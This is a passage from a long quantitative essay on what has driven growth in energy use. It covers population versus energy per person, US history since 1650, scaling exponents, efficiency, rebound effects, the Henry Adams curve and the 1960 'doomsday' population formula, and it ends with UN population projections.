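| 1950–1970 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 45% |
| 1965–2024 | 4.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 65% |
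| 1990–2004 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | almost unchanged | nearly all |

Energy per person grew fastest in the boom after the Second World War, so population's share of the growth in energy use is smallest in windows centred on those decades. Between 1990 and 2004, energy per person barely rose, partly because of the Soviet collapse. The 1965–2024 window includes the end of the boom and the whole of the slowdown, so population's 65% share averages very different periods.

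Population accounts for a large share of the growth in the window starting in 1500, mainly because Lenton and colleagues' estimates of energy use per person barely change before 1850. This stability is partly assumed. If energy use per person in 1500 was actually 75 gigajoules (GJ) instead of 44, population's share would be 90%.

It is also easy to get 85% by mistake, by comparing the Energy Institute's 600 EJ and the population of 8.2 billion for 2025 with the figures for 1500. The two energy totals count different things.

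Population's share of the growth in energy use depends on which energy sources are counted, even over the same period. Between 1800 and 2025, fossil fuel use grew about 1,440-fold and population about eight-fold, so population growth accounts for only 29% of the growth rate of fossil fuel use. When firewood and other traded energy are included, energy use grew about 30-fold, and population's share rises to 62%. A chart of fossil fuels alone therefore greatly overstates the contribution of rising energy use per person.

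Counting animal feed has a similar effect. Population growth accounts for 52% of the increase in energy use between 1850 and 2000 in the Encyclopédie's totals, which leave out feed, and 65% in Lenton and colleagues' totals, which include it.

### Why Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues stress energy per person

Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion about the years since 1500. In their model, rising energy use per person roughly tripled the effect of population growth on the environment.

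Most of the disagreement comes from how they express the result. Total energy use is population times energy per person, so the logarithms of the two increases add up to the logarithm of the total increase. Population rose 13-fold and energy per person tripled. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.6 and that of 3 is 1.1, so even on their figure population accounts for about 70% of the growth rate.

The remaining gap is between a three-fold and a 2.3-fold rise in energy per person. Their series runs to 2010, ten years later than Lenton and colleagues' figures, and energy use in emerging economies grew quickly in that decade. The model also uses round numbers, with pressure on the environment more than doubling between 1500 and 1800, doubling by 1900, doubling again by 1950 and tripling by 2000. Those steps multiply to a rise of at least 24-fold, which is consistent with either figure for energy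 per person.

Measuring the contributions in exajoules instead of growth rates gives different shares again. World energy use rose by 580 EJ between 1500 and 2000. If population had grown as it did but energy per person had stayed at 44 GJ, the world would have used 267 EJ in 2000, an increase of 247 EJ. If energy per person had risen to 100 GJ but population had stayed at 450 million, the increase would have been only 25 EJ. The remaining 308 EJ is the extra energy per person used by the extra people, so it required both factors to grow.

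| Part of the increase in energy use | 1500–2000 | 1965–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth alone | 43% | 48% |
| Higher energy per person alone | 4% | 21% |
| Both together | 53% | 31% |
| *Population's share using logarithms* | *76%* | *65%* |

Population's share for 1965–2024 is 79% if it includes the joint part and 48% if it doesn't, so an author can make population look more or less important by choosing whether to include that part. Logarithms divide the joint part between the two factors by a fixed rule, and the results for successive periods add up to the result for the whole period. That makes them better for studying exponential growth, which is a matter of percentage rates. Chaurasia's method instead tracks the interaction between factors, and separates population's direct effect from its indirect effects through changes in income and energy intensity.

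### The United States since 1650

Most of the 2.9% annual growth that Tom Murphy fitted to US energy use in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* came from population growth. There were 50,368 colonists in 1650 and 308.7 million Americans in 2010, the latter figure from Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials. The population therefore grew by an average of 2.4% a year, more than four-fifths of Murphy's rate. From 1650 to 1780, the colonial population grew by 3.1% a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics*, which is faster than Murphy's rate for energy use.

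The energy figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *Estimated Primary Energy Consumption in the United States, Selected Years, 1635-1945* starts with firewood alone and adds coal from 1850. Dividing its totals by population, with interpolation between decades where necessary, separates population growth from growth in energy per person. The last two rows use the totals for 2007 and 2025 in EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026) and populations of about 301 and 342 million.

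| Years | Energy use, growth per year | Population, growth per year | Energy per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1775 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 1775–1850 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 1900–1940 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1940–2007 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2007–2025 | −0.2% | 0.7% | −0.9% |

Energy per person was about 107 GJ in both 1775 and 1850, so the straight line on Murphy's chart for those 75 years reflects only population growth. Later, population growth slowed, but energy per person rose and partly offset the slowdown. Total energy use therefore looks steadier than either population or energy per person.

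A reader of Do the Math pointed out that US energy use per person peaked in 1978–79, so growth in total use since then has come from population. This fits Murphy's finding that US energy use began to fall below the exponential around 1980. Total use reached a record 99 quadrillion British thermal units (about 104 EJ) in 2007 and was 96 quadrillion in 2025, although the population had grown by about 40 million.

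The early figures are weak. A 1942 government study estimated how many cords of firewood Americans burned in each decade, and EIA converted the cords to energy at a fixed rate. The whole series omits horses, water mills, sailing ships and whale oil, so energy use per person was higher in 1775 than it shows.

The area covered also grew. According to a note in the 2024 edition of EIA's table, the firewood series begins with 12 of the 13 original colonies, plus Maine, Vermont and the future District of Columbia, and covers all 48 contiguous states by 1810. Its coverage generally follows settlement. Native Americans had burned wood on that land for thousands of years, but the colonial statistics count the colonists. Part of the recorded growth therefore comes from settlers taking over Native American land.

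The world as a whole cannot expand in this way. World population has grown by about 0.55% a year since 1500, less than a quarter of the US rate since 1650. Anyone who applies the American trend to the world is assuming either a population boom that the world never had or a much faster rise in energy per person.

### How energy use scales with population

A scaling exponent is another way to compare the two factors. DeLong and Burger (2015), in *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size*, fitted this formula to long historical records:

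E = e₀ × N^ε

Here e₀ is a constant and ε (epsilon) is the exponent. As population grows, energy use per person stays the same if ε is 1, falls if ε is below 1, and rises if ε is above 1. With an exponent of 1.63, for example, total energy use rises 3.1-fold and energy use per person rises 55% when population doubles.

They plotted the logarithm of energy use against the logarithm of population, which turns the formula into a straight line with slope ε. If the logarithm of energy use rises ε times as fast as that of population, population's share of the growth is 1/ε.

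| Record | Exponent ε | Population's share, 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790–2012 | 1.42 | 70% |
| World | 1.63 | 61% |
| England and Wales, 1560–2000 | 1.90 | 53% |
| Sweden, 1800–2000 | 2.09 | 48% |

The world figure is close to the 65% for 1965–2024, and the American figure is the highest of the four, as the colonial and frontier history would suggest. But a single exponent doesn't show how much the relationship changed over time. DeLong and Burger also fitted the slope to a moving window of 19 consecutive measurements and smoothed the results. The world exponent fell from a little over 2 in the 1960s, when energy per person was rising about as fast as population, to about 1 in the 1980s, when energy per person was hardly rising.

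Industrialization raised the exponent in both European records. In England and Wales it averaged 1.07 before 1780 and 1.73 afterwards. In Sweden it averaged 0.35 before 1830, while energy per person was falling as population grew, and 2.50 afterwards. The Swedish change came later and more abruptly because coal did not become a major fuel there until the end of the nineteenth century. The exponents dropped sharply during the world wars and the oil crises of the 1970s.

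DeLong and Burger conclude that energy supply has outpaced population, so the number of people the Earth could support rose faster than the number living on it. The exponents are consistent with this but don't prove it. Population and energy use both rose for most of the past two centuries, and any two quantities that do so will fit a power law closely. The fits for the world, the United States, and England and Wales have R² values of 0.98 or 0.99, and the exponents' margins of error are only a few hundredths. Autocorrelation probably makes those margins too narrow, as with Gurovich's growth rate.

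The exponent also depends on whether the comparison is across time or across countries. DeLong and Burger cite a study that compared countries and found an exponent of 0.75, meaning that countries with more people tend to use less energy per person. That doesn't contradict their own result, because the comparison across countries mostly reflects which countries happen to be populous and which rich. India's large population, for example, isn't why Indians use little energy.

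### Each factor changes the other

Splitting the growth rate treats population and energy per person as separate, but each affects the other. Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues make this criticism of the formula their own model uses, the IPAT equation, in which environmental impact (I) equals population (P) times affluence (A) times technology (T). They interpret affluence as energy per person. They argue that the link between population and energy differs between types of society:

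- Among foragers, the food available in the wild limits the number of people, and foragers can do little to increase it.
- In farming societies, food still limits population, but more people can also work the land harder and produce more food. Better farming therefore tends to produce more people instead of richer ones.
- In industrial societies, better technology mainly raises energy per person. Parents have fewer children, and by births alone the population would shrink.

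On this account, industrial energy also increased the number of people in the rest of the world. Medicine, synthetic fertiliser and long-distance transport of food lowered death rates in farming regions where birth rates were still high. The split counts those extra people as population growth, even though many of them survived because other people were burning coal and oil. Murphy writes on Do the Math that "surplus energy grows babies", and notes that population growth sped up when coal came into wide use.

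If that is right, the 65% share for population since 1965 understates the role of energy. But at higher incomes, more energy per person has gone with slower population growth. DeLong and Burger acknowledge that birth rates have fallen as energy use and wealth have risen, though they also cite evidence that birth rates rose again in some countries with very high energy use. Demographers still disagree about what causes fertility to fall.

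The split can't separate these effects because E = N × e holds by definition, whatever causes population and energy per person to change. It can still rule out some claims. For example, on EIA's figures, US energy use per person did not rise between 1775 and 1850, so the growth in total US energy use over that period can't have come from Americans living more energy-intensive lives.

### Countries at different stages

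World averages can also mislead, because average energy use per person can fall even if nobody uses less. Suppose that one billion people use 200 GJ each and three billion use 20 GJ each, an average of 65 GJ. If the poorer group doubles to six billion and nothing else changes, the average drops to 46 GJ. Applied to the world as a whole, the formula gives a 75% rise in population partly offset by a 30% fall in energy per person. Total energy use rises by 23%, entirely because of population growth in the poorer group.

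Differences between real countries are larger than this. *Does population growth drive energy use?*, from the university-based data project Visualizing Energy, reports that the average Qatari uses more than 700 GJ a year and the average Filipino 19 GJ. The two countries use roughly the same amount of energy, although the Philippines has 38 times as many people. Canada and Uganda have similar populations, but Canada uses 167 times as much energy. One more person in Qatar therefore adds as much to world energy use as about 37 more people in the Philippines, but a calculation based on the world average assigns the same energy use to each person.

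Most population growth in recent decades has been in places where people use little energy, while growth in energy use per person has shifted from rich countries to emerging ones. Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues estimate that use of modern energy (mainly fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear power) per person in the industrial core countries rose from 85 GJ in 1900 to 280 GJ in 1980, then declined slightly. They estimate that it rose from 4 GJ in 1900 to 99 GJ in 2010 among the industrial population of developing countries. The world average of the past few decades therefore combines one group whose use per person is nearly level with another whose use is still rising towards that level.

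A breakdown by country group can separate the effect of more people from that of more energy per person. *Energy and Population* (Darmstadter, 2004) does this for the 1990s by adding the growth rates of population, income per person and energy intensity. In both industrial and developing regions, income per person contributed more than population to the growth of energy use, and falling energy intensity reduced that growth by much more than population growth added to it. The comparison leaves out the former Soviet bloc because its economies were too erratic in those years.

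Darmstadter's result is compatible with the finding that population accounted for nearly all of the growth in world energy use between 1990 and 2004. Darmstadter compares population with income alone, while the simpler split compares it with energy per person, which combines income and energy intensity. When intensity falls about as fast as income rises, energy per person stays flat. The simpler split then attributes all of the growth to population, even if income pushed energy use up more than population did. The Soviet collapse added to this effect in the world totals.

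Chaurasia more recently studied the 44 countries that account for nearly all of the increase in energy use from 1990 to 2019, and found that population growth had a significant effect on world energy use, but that its contribution varied widely between countries. Chaurasia also warns against the common shortcut of running a regression on many countries to see how strongly population predicts energy use. Such a regression can be misleading because the factors must add up to the total by definition.

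Chaurasia describes an alternative, which divides up the variation between countries. If a stands for the logarithm of each ratio, population's share of the variation is

[Var(a_N) + Cov(a_N, a_income) + Cov(a_N, a_intensity)] / Var(a_E)

Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity differs between countries, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The formula explains why energy use grew faster in some countries than in others, but not why it grew at all. If population had grown by the same 1.5% a year in every country, its variance and its share of the differences would both be zero, even though it would still have supplied much of the growth everywhere.

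National accounts also leave out the energy used to make imported goods, a gap that several readers of Do the Math raised about the American figures. When a country imports goods that it used to make, that energy moves to another country's total. This shift may account for some of the fall in American energy use per person since 2007 and some of the rise in emerging economies. It cancels out in the world total, where every import is also an export.

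## Separating efficiency gains from energy use

As machines become more efficient, useful energy grows faster than primary energy. Between 1971 and 2020, the world's useful energy grew 3.7-fold and its primary energy use 2.3-fold. Because an efficient machine needs less fuel for the same task, efficiency raises primary energy use only if it makes light, heat or motion so cheap that people's extra use outweighs the saving. Economists disagree about how often that happens.

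### What better machines do to each curve

Useful energy (U) is primary energy (P) multiplied by the conversion efficiency η (eta), the share of the energy that reaches the task:

U = P × η

The growth rates of P and η add to give the growth rate of useful energy, just as those of population and energy per person add to give the growth rate of total energy use. If primary energy grows by 2% a year and efficiency by 1%, useful energy grows by about 3%. But if people want a fixed amount of light, doubling η halves the fuel they need.

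Lighting has improved enormously. The table uses efficiencies from notes by Nat Eliason on one of Smil's books.

| Source of light | Share of the fuel's energy that becomes light | Fuel needed for 1 megajoule of light |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow or wax candle | 0.01% | 10,000 MJ |
| Edison's bulb, 1880s | about 0.1% | about 1,000 MJ |
| Modern lamp, electricity from gas | about 9% | about 11 MJ |

The best modern lamps turn up to 15% of their electricity into light. The 9% in the table also includes the loss at the power station, and it matches a gas plant that turns about 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Only the best gas plants do that well, so most users of electric light get less than 9%. At 9%, a family that replaced candles with such lamps could use 900 times as much light without burning more fuel.

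Heating has improved much less than lighting, because stoves were never as wasteful as candles. In less than fifty years, Smil lived in homes with a wood stove (30–35% efficient), a coal stove (45%), an oil furnace (60%) and finally a gas furnace (97%). Delivering 30 gigajoules (GJ) of heat takes 86 to 100 GJ of fuel in the wood stove and 31 GJ in the gas furnace. Furnaces have almost no room left to improve, but a heat pump can deliver more heat than the electricity it uses, because it moves heat in from outdoors.

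A country's average efficiency also depends on what people use energy for. In 1800 a coal stove or boiler converted up to 25–30% of its fuel's energy into useful heat, while a steam engine converted about 2% into work. Burning a larger share of the coal in engines would have lowered the average even as the engines improved.

### Useful energy since 1971

Nobody meters useful energy, so researchers estimate it. The most detailed estimate is by Brockway, Heun and colleagues (2024), in *A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database*. They start from the IEA's statistics on final energy, meaning the petrol, gas, electricity and so on that reach users. They divide each of these among 85 kinds of machine, such as cars, boilers and electric motors, and multiply each amount by the machine's efficiency. Where a country has no data on its machines, they use figures from a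 comparable country. They also include food and animal feed, which supplied less than 10% of the total at each of the primary, final and useful stages.

| World total | Growth, 1971–2020 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | 2.34 times | 1.7% |
| Final energy | 2.12 times | 1.5% |
| Useful energy | 3.71 times | 2.7% |
| Useful exergy | 3.20 times | 2.4% |

Exergy is the largest amount of work that a flow of energy could do, so it reflects the energy's quality as well as its quantity. Electricity can be converted almost entirely into work, but when it is 0°C outside and 20°C indoors, at most 1 − 273/293, or about 7%, of the heat in a room can be. A gas furnace that delivers 97% of its fuel's energy as heat therefore delivers only about 7% of the fuel's exergy.

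Between 1971 and 2020, the share of primary energy that became useful energy rose from 30% to 47%. Better machines and greater use of electrical ones raised the efficiency of turning final energy into useful energy from 37% to 65%. But a larger share of primary energy was lost before reaching users, because people used more electricity from fossil fuels, and power stations that burn them lose most of the fuel's energy. Measured as exergy, overall efficiency rose only from 12% to 16%, partly because people added many uses with low exergy efficiency, such as air conditioning. Researchers call this efficiency dilution.

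Efficiency therefore added about 0.9 percentage points a year to the growth of useful energy, or about 0.7 points to the growth of useful exergy. The energy figure is less reliable. An older database in De Stercke's *Dynamics of Energy Systems* (2014), covering 1900 to 2010, gives very different efficiencies for turning final energy into useful energy.

| Final-to-useful efficiency | 1971 | 2010 | Growth per year |
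|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, Brockway and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 1.2% |
| Energy, De Stercke | 44% | 48% | 0.2% |
| Exergy, Brockway and colleagues | 15% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Exergy, De Stercke | 17% | 22% | 0.7% |

The two databases nearly agree on how fast exergy efficiency grew, but their growth rates for energy efficiency differ six-fold. Some of the rise in both databases may be an accounting artifact, because the IEA's figures for heat use in the former Soviet countries jump after 1990, and heat has a high energy efficiency.

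De Stercke also finds that useful energy follows economic output more closely than primary energy does. This is plausible, since people buy fuel for the warmth and movement it provides. But De Stercke estimated efficiencies from income per person, so some of the link between useful energy and the economy comes from the method.

### Useful energy since 1800

Estimates for the nineteenth century are much rougher. In *An excerpt from Vaclav Smil’s How the World Really Works* (Rowe, 2025), Smil calculates that fossil fuel use grew 60-fold in the nineteenth century, 16-fold in the twentieth and about 1,500-fold over 220 years. He puts the average efficiency of using these fuels at no more than 15% in 1800, nearly 20% in 1900 and about 50% in 2000. By his figures, useful energy from fossil fuels therefore grew nearly 40-fold in the twentieth century and has grown about 3,500-fold since 1800.

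The 3,500-fold rise in useful fossil energy runs from 1800 to 2000, but the 1,500-fold rise in fuel runs to 2020. Smil's figures per person imply that useful fossil energy rose from about 0.05 exajoules (EJ) in 1800 to 171 EJ in 2000. By 2020 it was about 265 EJ, or some 5,300 times its 1800 level, which is the multiple to compare with the rise in fuel.

Smil supports the 50% figure with IEA accounts for 2013, which he says show a primary supply of 18.8 billion tonnes of oil equivalent and final consumption of 9.3 billion. This check fails because final consumption includes energy that users' cars and boilers go on to waste, and because 18.8 billion tonnes is about 790 EJ, well above what the world used even in 2025. The 50% may still be about right, since Brockway and colleagues get 47% for 2020 with a much more careful method.

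By these figures, the average person now has nearly 700 times as much useful energy from fossil fuels as in 1800. Smil concludes that this is the increase in all useful energy, but hardly anyone used fossil fuels in 1800. People burned about 22 EJ of fuel that year, nearly all of it wood and other plant matter. Smil says that traditional uses of such fuel for heat were less than 10% efficient, so it supplied at most about 2.2 EJ of useful energy, over 40 times as much as coal did. He also says that by 2000 fossil fuels supplied nearly 20 times as much useful energy as plant fuels, which puts the total for that year at about 180 EJ.

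| What grew | Increase, 1800–2000 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel use | about 960 times | 3.5% |
| Useful energy from fossil fuels | about 3,500 times | 4.2% |
| Use of fossil and plant fuels | about 17 times | 1.4% |
| Useful energy from fossil and plant fuels | about 80 times | 2.2% |

Useful energy per person from all fuels rose about 13-fold over those two centuries, or about 27-fold if wood fires were only 5% efficient. The real increase was probably smaller than either figure, because these totals leave out human and animal muscle, which still supplied more than 90% of mechanical energy in 1800. Better conversion has added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in useful energy since 1800, close to its contribution since 1971.

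### The Henry Adams curve

The best-known claim about useful energy comes from *Where Is My Flying Car?* by J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist. Hall says that the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for some 300 years, a trend he calls the Henry Adams curve. He attributes 3 percentage points of that growth to population growth, 2 to better efficiency and 2 to higher energy use per person.

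The American historian Henry Adams estimated in the early twentieth century that the power people got from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is growth of about 7% a year. By his estimate, the power from each ton tripled or quadrupled over those sixty years, so about 2 of those 7 percentage points came from better efficiency.

Records of total energy use show nothing close to 7% growth a year. Even adding Hall's 2% for efficiency to the growth of American energy use gives only 4.8% a year for 1850–1900 and 4.0% for 1940–2007. Hall's 3% for population growth fits the United States before 1850 but not since 1900, and it has never fitted the world.

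Confusing the 7% with its per-person part, which Hall puts at 2%, leads to large errors. The economist Robin Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that if energy use had stayed on its pre-1970 trend, people would now each use about 30 times as much energy. Fifty years of growth at 7% would give roughly that factor, but fifty years at 2% would give only 2.7.

Hall's chart shows only this per-person part, for the United States. A smooth curve follows the data up to the 1970s, and then energy use flattens while the curve keeps climbing. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), a detailed critique, objects to how Hall drew it:

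- The vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts per person instead of zero, which more than doubles the apparent increase.
- The smooth curve is not a true exponential. Hall took one that grows by 2% a year and added a constant 2.5 kilowatts to it, without saying so in the book.
- The data leave out some important energy sources before 1949. With these included, energy use per person stayed at about 4 kilowatts for most of the nineteenth century and peaked at 12 kilowatts in 1979.

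Because of the added constant, the growth rate of the total rises over time, even though the exponential part grows at a steady rate. Suppose the curve gives 12 kilowatts per person in 1979, of which 2.5 are constant and 9.5 grow by 2% a year. Total energy use per person then grows by 1.6% a year in 1979 but by only about 0.9% in 1897. In the fuller data, actual growth averaged 1.4% a year between 1897 and 1973, and energy use per person has risen about three-fold since 1800.

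Hall defends the constant by arguing that firewood should not count. He says that in early America food powered nearly all useful work and tallow gave nearly all the light, yet the official series omits both. Wood only heated houses, and did so badly enough that Thomas Jefferson had to break the ice on his washbasin on winter mornings. When Hall excludes wood, he finds that fossil fuel use per person fits an exponential very well in the nineteenth century.

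He has a point about wood, since an open fire sends most of its heat up the chimney. But it would be consistent to multiply the energy in every fuel by the efficiency with which it was used, including the coal burned in inefficient early steam engines, instead of leaving out wood and counting the other fuels in full.

Hall also answers the objection that Americans stopped needing more energy because their machines became more efficient. Efficiency gains were always part of the 7%, so they would have had to speed up after the 1970s to make up for flat energy use per person. Worldwide, efficiency has risen by 0.9% a year since 1971, about the same rate as over the previous two centuries. So Hall is probably right that Americans' useful energy per person has grown more slowly since the 1970s.

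Hall argues that flat energy use held back technology, which is much harder to show. According to the critique, the flattening was real, but Americans' lives also improved during earlier periods when energy use per person was not rising. Smil points to the oil price, which quintupled between October 1973 and March 1974, but thinks growth in energy use would have slowed anyway because use was already so large.

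### Falling energy intensity

Energy intensity, or energy use per unit of output, is easier to measure than useful energy, but it depends on what an economy produces as well as how efficient its machines are. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 1971 and 2018 world output grew by 3.1% a year and primary energy use by 2.0%. Intensity therefore fell by about 1.1% a year.

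Subtracting population growth leaves growth of about 1.6% a year in income per person and 0.5% in energy use per person. Falling intensity cancelled about two-thirds of the effect of higher incomes, a somewhat larger share than over the 75 years of Energy Institute data. If output had grown just as fast but intensity had stayed at its 1971 level, the world would have used about two-thirds more energy in 2018. That comparison is artificial because cheaper light, heat and transport helped the economy grow.

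Better conversion explains most of the fall in intensity. Useful energy grew by about 2.7% a year, slightly slower than output, so useful energy per unit of output fell by only about 0.4% a year. The rest reflects what people buy as they get richer. A study of 99 countries, cited in Brockway and colleagues' review, found that where income per person was 1% higher, energy use per person was about 0.7% higher, so richer countries used less energy per dollar. If that relationship also held over time, income growth of 1.6% a year would lower intensity by about 0.5% a year, a little under half of the actual fall.

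Recent progress has been slow. IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) puts the improvement since 2000 at about 30%, or 1.4% a year. The IEA puts the average since 2019 at 1.3%, against an international goal of 4% a year by 2030. IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates about 1% for 2024 and 1.8% for 2025, with more than 3% in China and more than 4% in India.

Many official scenarios assume much faster progress. Brockway and colleagues' review compares fifteen of them for the 2020s. In nine, final energy per unit of output falls by more than 2.4% a year, at least twice the average rate since 1971. Brockway and colleagues also find that the models behind such scenarios leave out many of the ways people respond to better efficiency, so they may underestimate future energy demand.

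### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the extra energy use that follows when better efficiency makes an energy service cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in *The Coal Question* in 1865. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. Steam engines are a good example. The earliest ones wasted so much coal that they were practical only at mines, where fuel was at hand. Better engines burned less coal for each task but could be used in far more places.

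Economists express rebound as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If engineers expect better motors to save 10 EJ and the world saves only 4 EJ, the rebound is 60%. If energy use rises, the rebound is more than 100%, which economists call backfire.

The direct part of the effect depends on how strongly people respond to cost. Suppose driving costs p/η per kilometre in fuel, where p is the fuel price and η the car's efficiency, and that a 1% fall in this cost makes people drive ε% more. Fuel use F then varies as

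F ∝ η^(ε − 1)

When ε is 0.3, a 10% gain in efficiency cuts fuel use by about 6.5%, instead of 9% without rebound. Fuel use rises with efficiency only when ε is above 1. For small improvements, the direct rebound equals ε.

Two other effects add to this. Drivers spend the money they save on goods and flights that also take energy to provide. And if many people buy efficient cars, the price of petrol falls, other users buy more of it, and the economy grows a little faster. The economy-wide rebound includes all three effects.

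Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 estimates of economy-wide rebound. Most come from computer models of whole economies, in which researchers raise energy productivity by, say, 5% and let prices, wages and trade adjust.

| Method | Estimates | Average rebound |
|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium models (detailed models of whole economies) | 21 | 58% |
| Other models of the economy | 4 | 62% |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% |
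| Growth accounting (splitting growth into its sources) | 4 | 46% |

The review concludes that rebound may erode more than half of expected savings. That is a reasonable central estimate, but the range is very wide. Varying the assumptions in the general equilibrium models gave results from about 12% to more than 200%. Models of similar design gave rebound of about 30% for the United Kingdom and more than 130% for Scotland, a difference due mainly to Scotland's large electricity exports. One statistical study got −2,716% for Brazil, which the review calls implausible. The review says that ten of its twelve estimates from other methods are about 50% or more, but three of the twelve are 40% or less, so at most nine can be.

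The models may overestimate rebound because almost all of them treat better efficiency as free. An efficient boiler or car often costs more to buy, which leaves the buyer less to spend on other things that use energy. Fullerton and Ta (2020) make this argument in *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound*. The models also leave out the labour and materials that new technology often saves along with energy, and including those savings would probably raise the estimates.

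The review gives most weight to two studies. One uses a model of the global economy that includes actual efficiency policies, and estimates rebound at 52% by 2030. The other analyses American data from 1973 to 2016 with few prior assumptions, and finds that rebound reaches about 100% after four years. David Stern, who co-wrote the American study, nevertheless writes in a survey (Stern, 2020) that nobody has a definitive estimate, although some evidence suggests a large effect. *The rebound effect* (Stern, 2025) adds that researchers still disagree about backfire.

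Rebound is probably larger in poorer countries, where many people cannot yet afford all the light, cooling and transport they want. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, a reply to economists who consider rebound modest, cites estimates well above 100% for Malaysia, China, India and Korea. The Institute accuses those economists of choosing their studies selectively, but as a party to the dispute it is likely to have done the same. Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González (2025), in *Worldwide Rebound Effects*, apply one method to 43 countries, which makes comparisons fairer. But they estimate only the direct and indirect effects, leaving out changes in prices and economic growth.

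These estimates give a rough idea of how efficiency has affected primary energy use, which rose by 1.7% a year between 1971 and 2020 while conversion efficiency rose by 0.9% a year. Without the efficiency gains, primary energy use would have grown by about 2.2% a year if rebound was 50%, and by the same 1.7% if rebound was 100%. Efficiency gains could account for all of the growth only if rebound were nearly 300%, far above the average for any of the four methods.

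## Projecting energy use with falling fertility

Population growth has accounted for about two-thirds of the growth rate of world energy use since 1965, so projecting energy use requires projecting population. The most famous curve fitted to world population reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but that date has passed and the population is a little over 8 billion.

### The curve that reached infinity

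Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They started from the standard equation for growth:

dN/dt = a × N

Here N is the population and a is its growth rate. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against hunger and danger, so they let a rise almost in proportion to N. The solution is a hyperbola, and the best fit was

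N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is nearly 1, so the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains: 34 years from 1960, then 17, then 8. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

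The curve deserved to be taken seriously because it had a plausible mechanism and typically missed the 24 estimates by only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. That is true of the time covered, but in their formula the population doubled about five times in the first 1,958 years and would double infinitely often in the 69 years left before the date. The formula also fails when run backwards, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

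| Start of year | Population on the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2017 | 19 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades, world population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But even if the date is postponed by the full 5.5 years, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the actual number.

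The growth rate showed that the formula was failing earlier than the total did. The formula required population growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 53% in 2025. Actual growth was about 2% a year in the early 1970s and then slowed as women had fewer children. From 1980 onwards the formula required more than 2% a year, which the world never reached again, but the totals did not cross for another fifteen years. Checks on a curve of energy use should therefore include its percentage growth rate, because the total can stay close to a failing curve for decades.

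Von Foerster and colleagues, who did not expect the population to become infinite either, proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control on births that would hold the population steady. They calculated that it would have to cut the average family to a little over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that this kind of self-regulation was their real subject. World fertility is now about 2.2 children per woman, close to their target, without any worldwide control on births.

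The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner repeated the forecast in 1975. As Mullan and Haqq-Misra recount, he took a population of 3.7 billion growing by 74 million a year. He used the hyperbola, in which the time left is 1 / (γ₀N), rather than a constant 2% growth rate. With γ₀ = 5.0 × 10⁻¹² per year, taken from the 1960 paper, this gives 54 years from 1972, or 2026. The two forecasts agree on the year because they share this constant, so the second added little evidence.

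Von Hoerner also calculated when food would run out. A hectare that yields 3 tonnes of grain, at 3.7 kilocalories per gram, feeds about 12 people on 2,500 kilocalories a day. Farming all the land on Earth at that yield would feed 180 billion people, which the hyperbola reached around 2025. Real grain yields in the early 1970s were below 2 tonnes per hectare, which would have cut the limit to about 100 billion. The mistake hardly mattered, because the hyperbola rises from 100 billion to 180 billion in less than a year.

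### What demographers now expect

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million lower than it expected a decade earlier. *World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before. The UN usually revises its projections every two years, but in October 2026 it still listed the 2024 edition as its latest.

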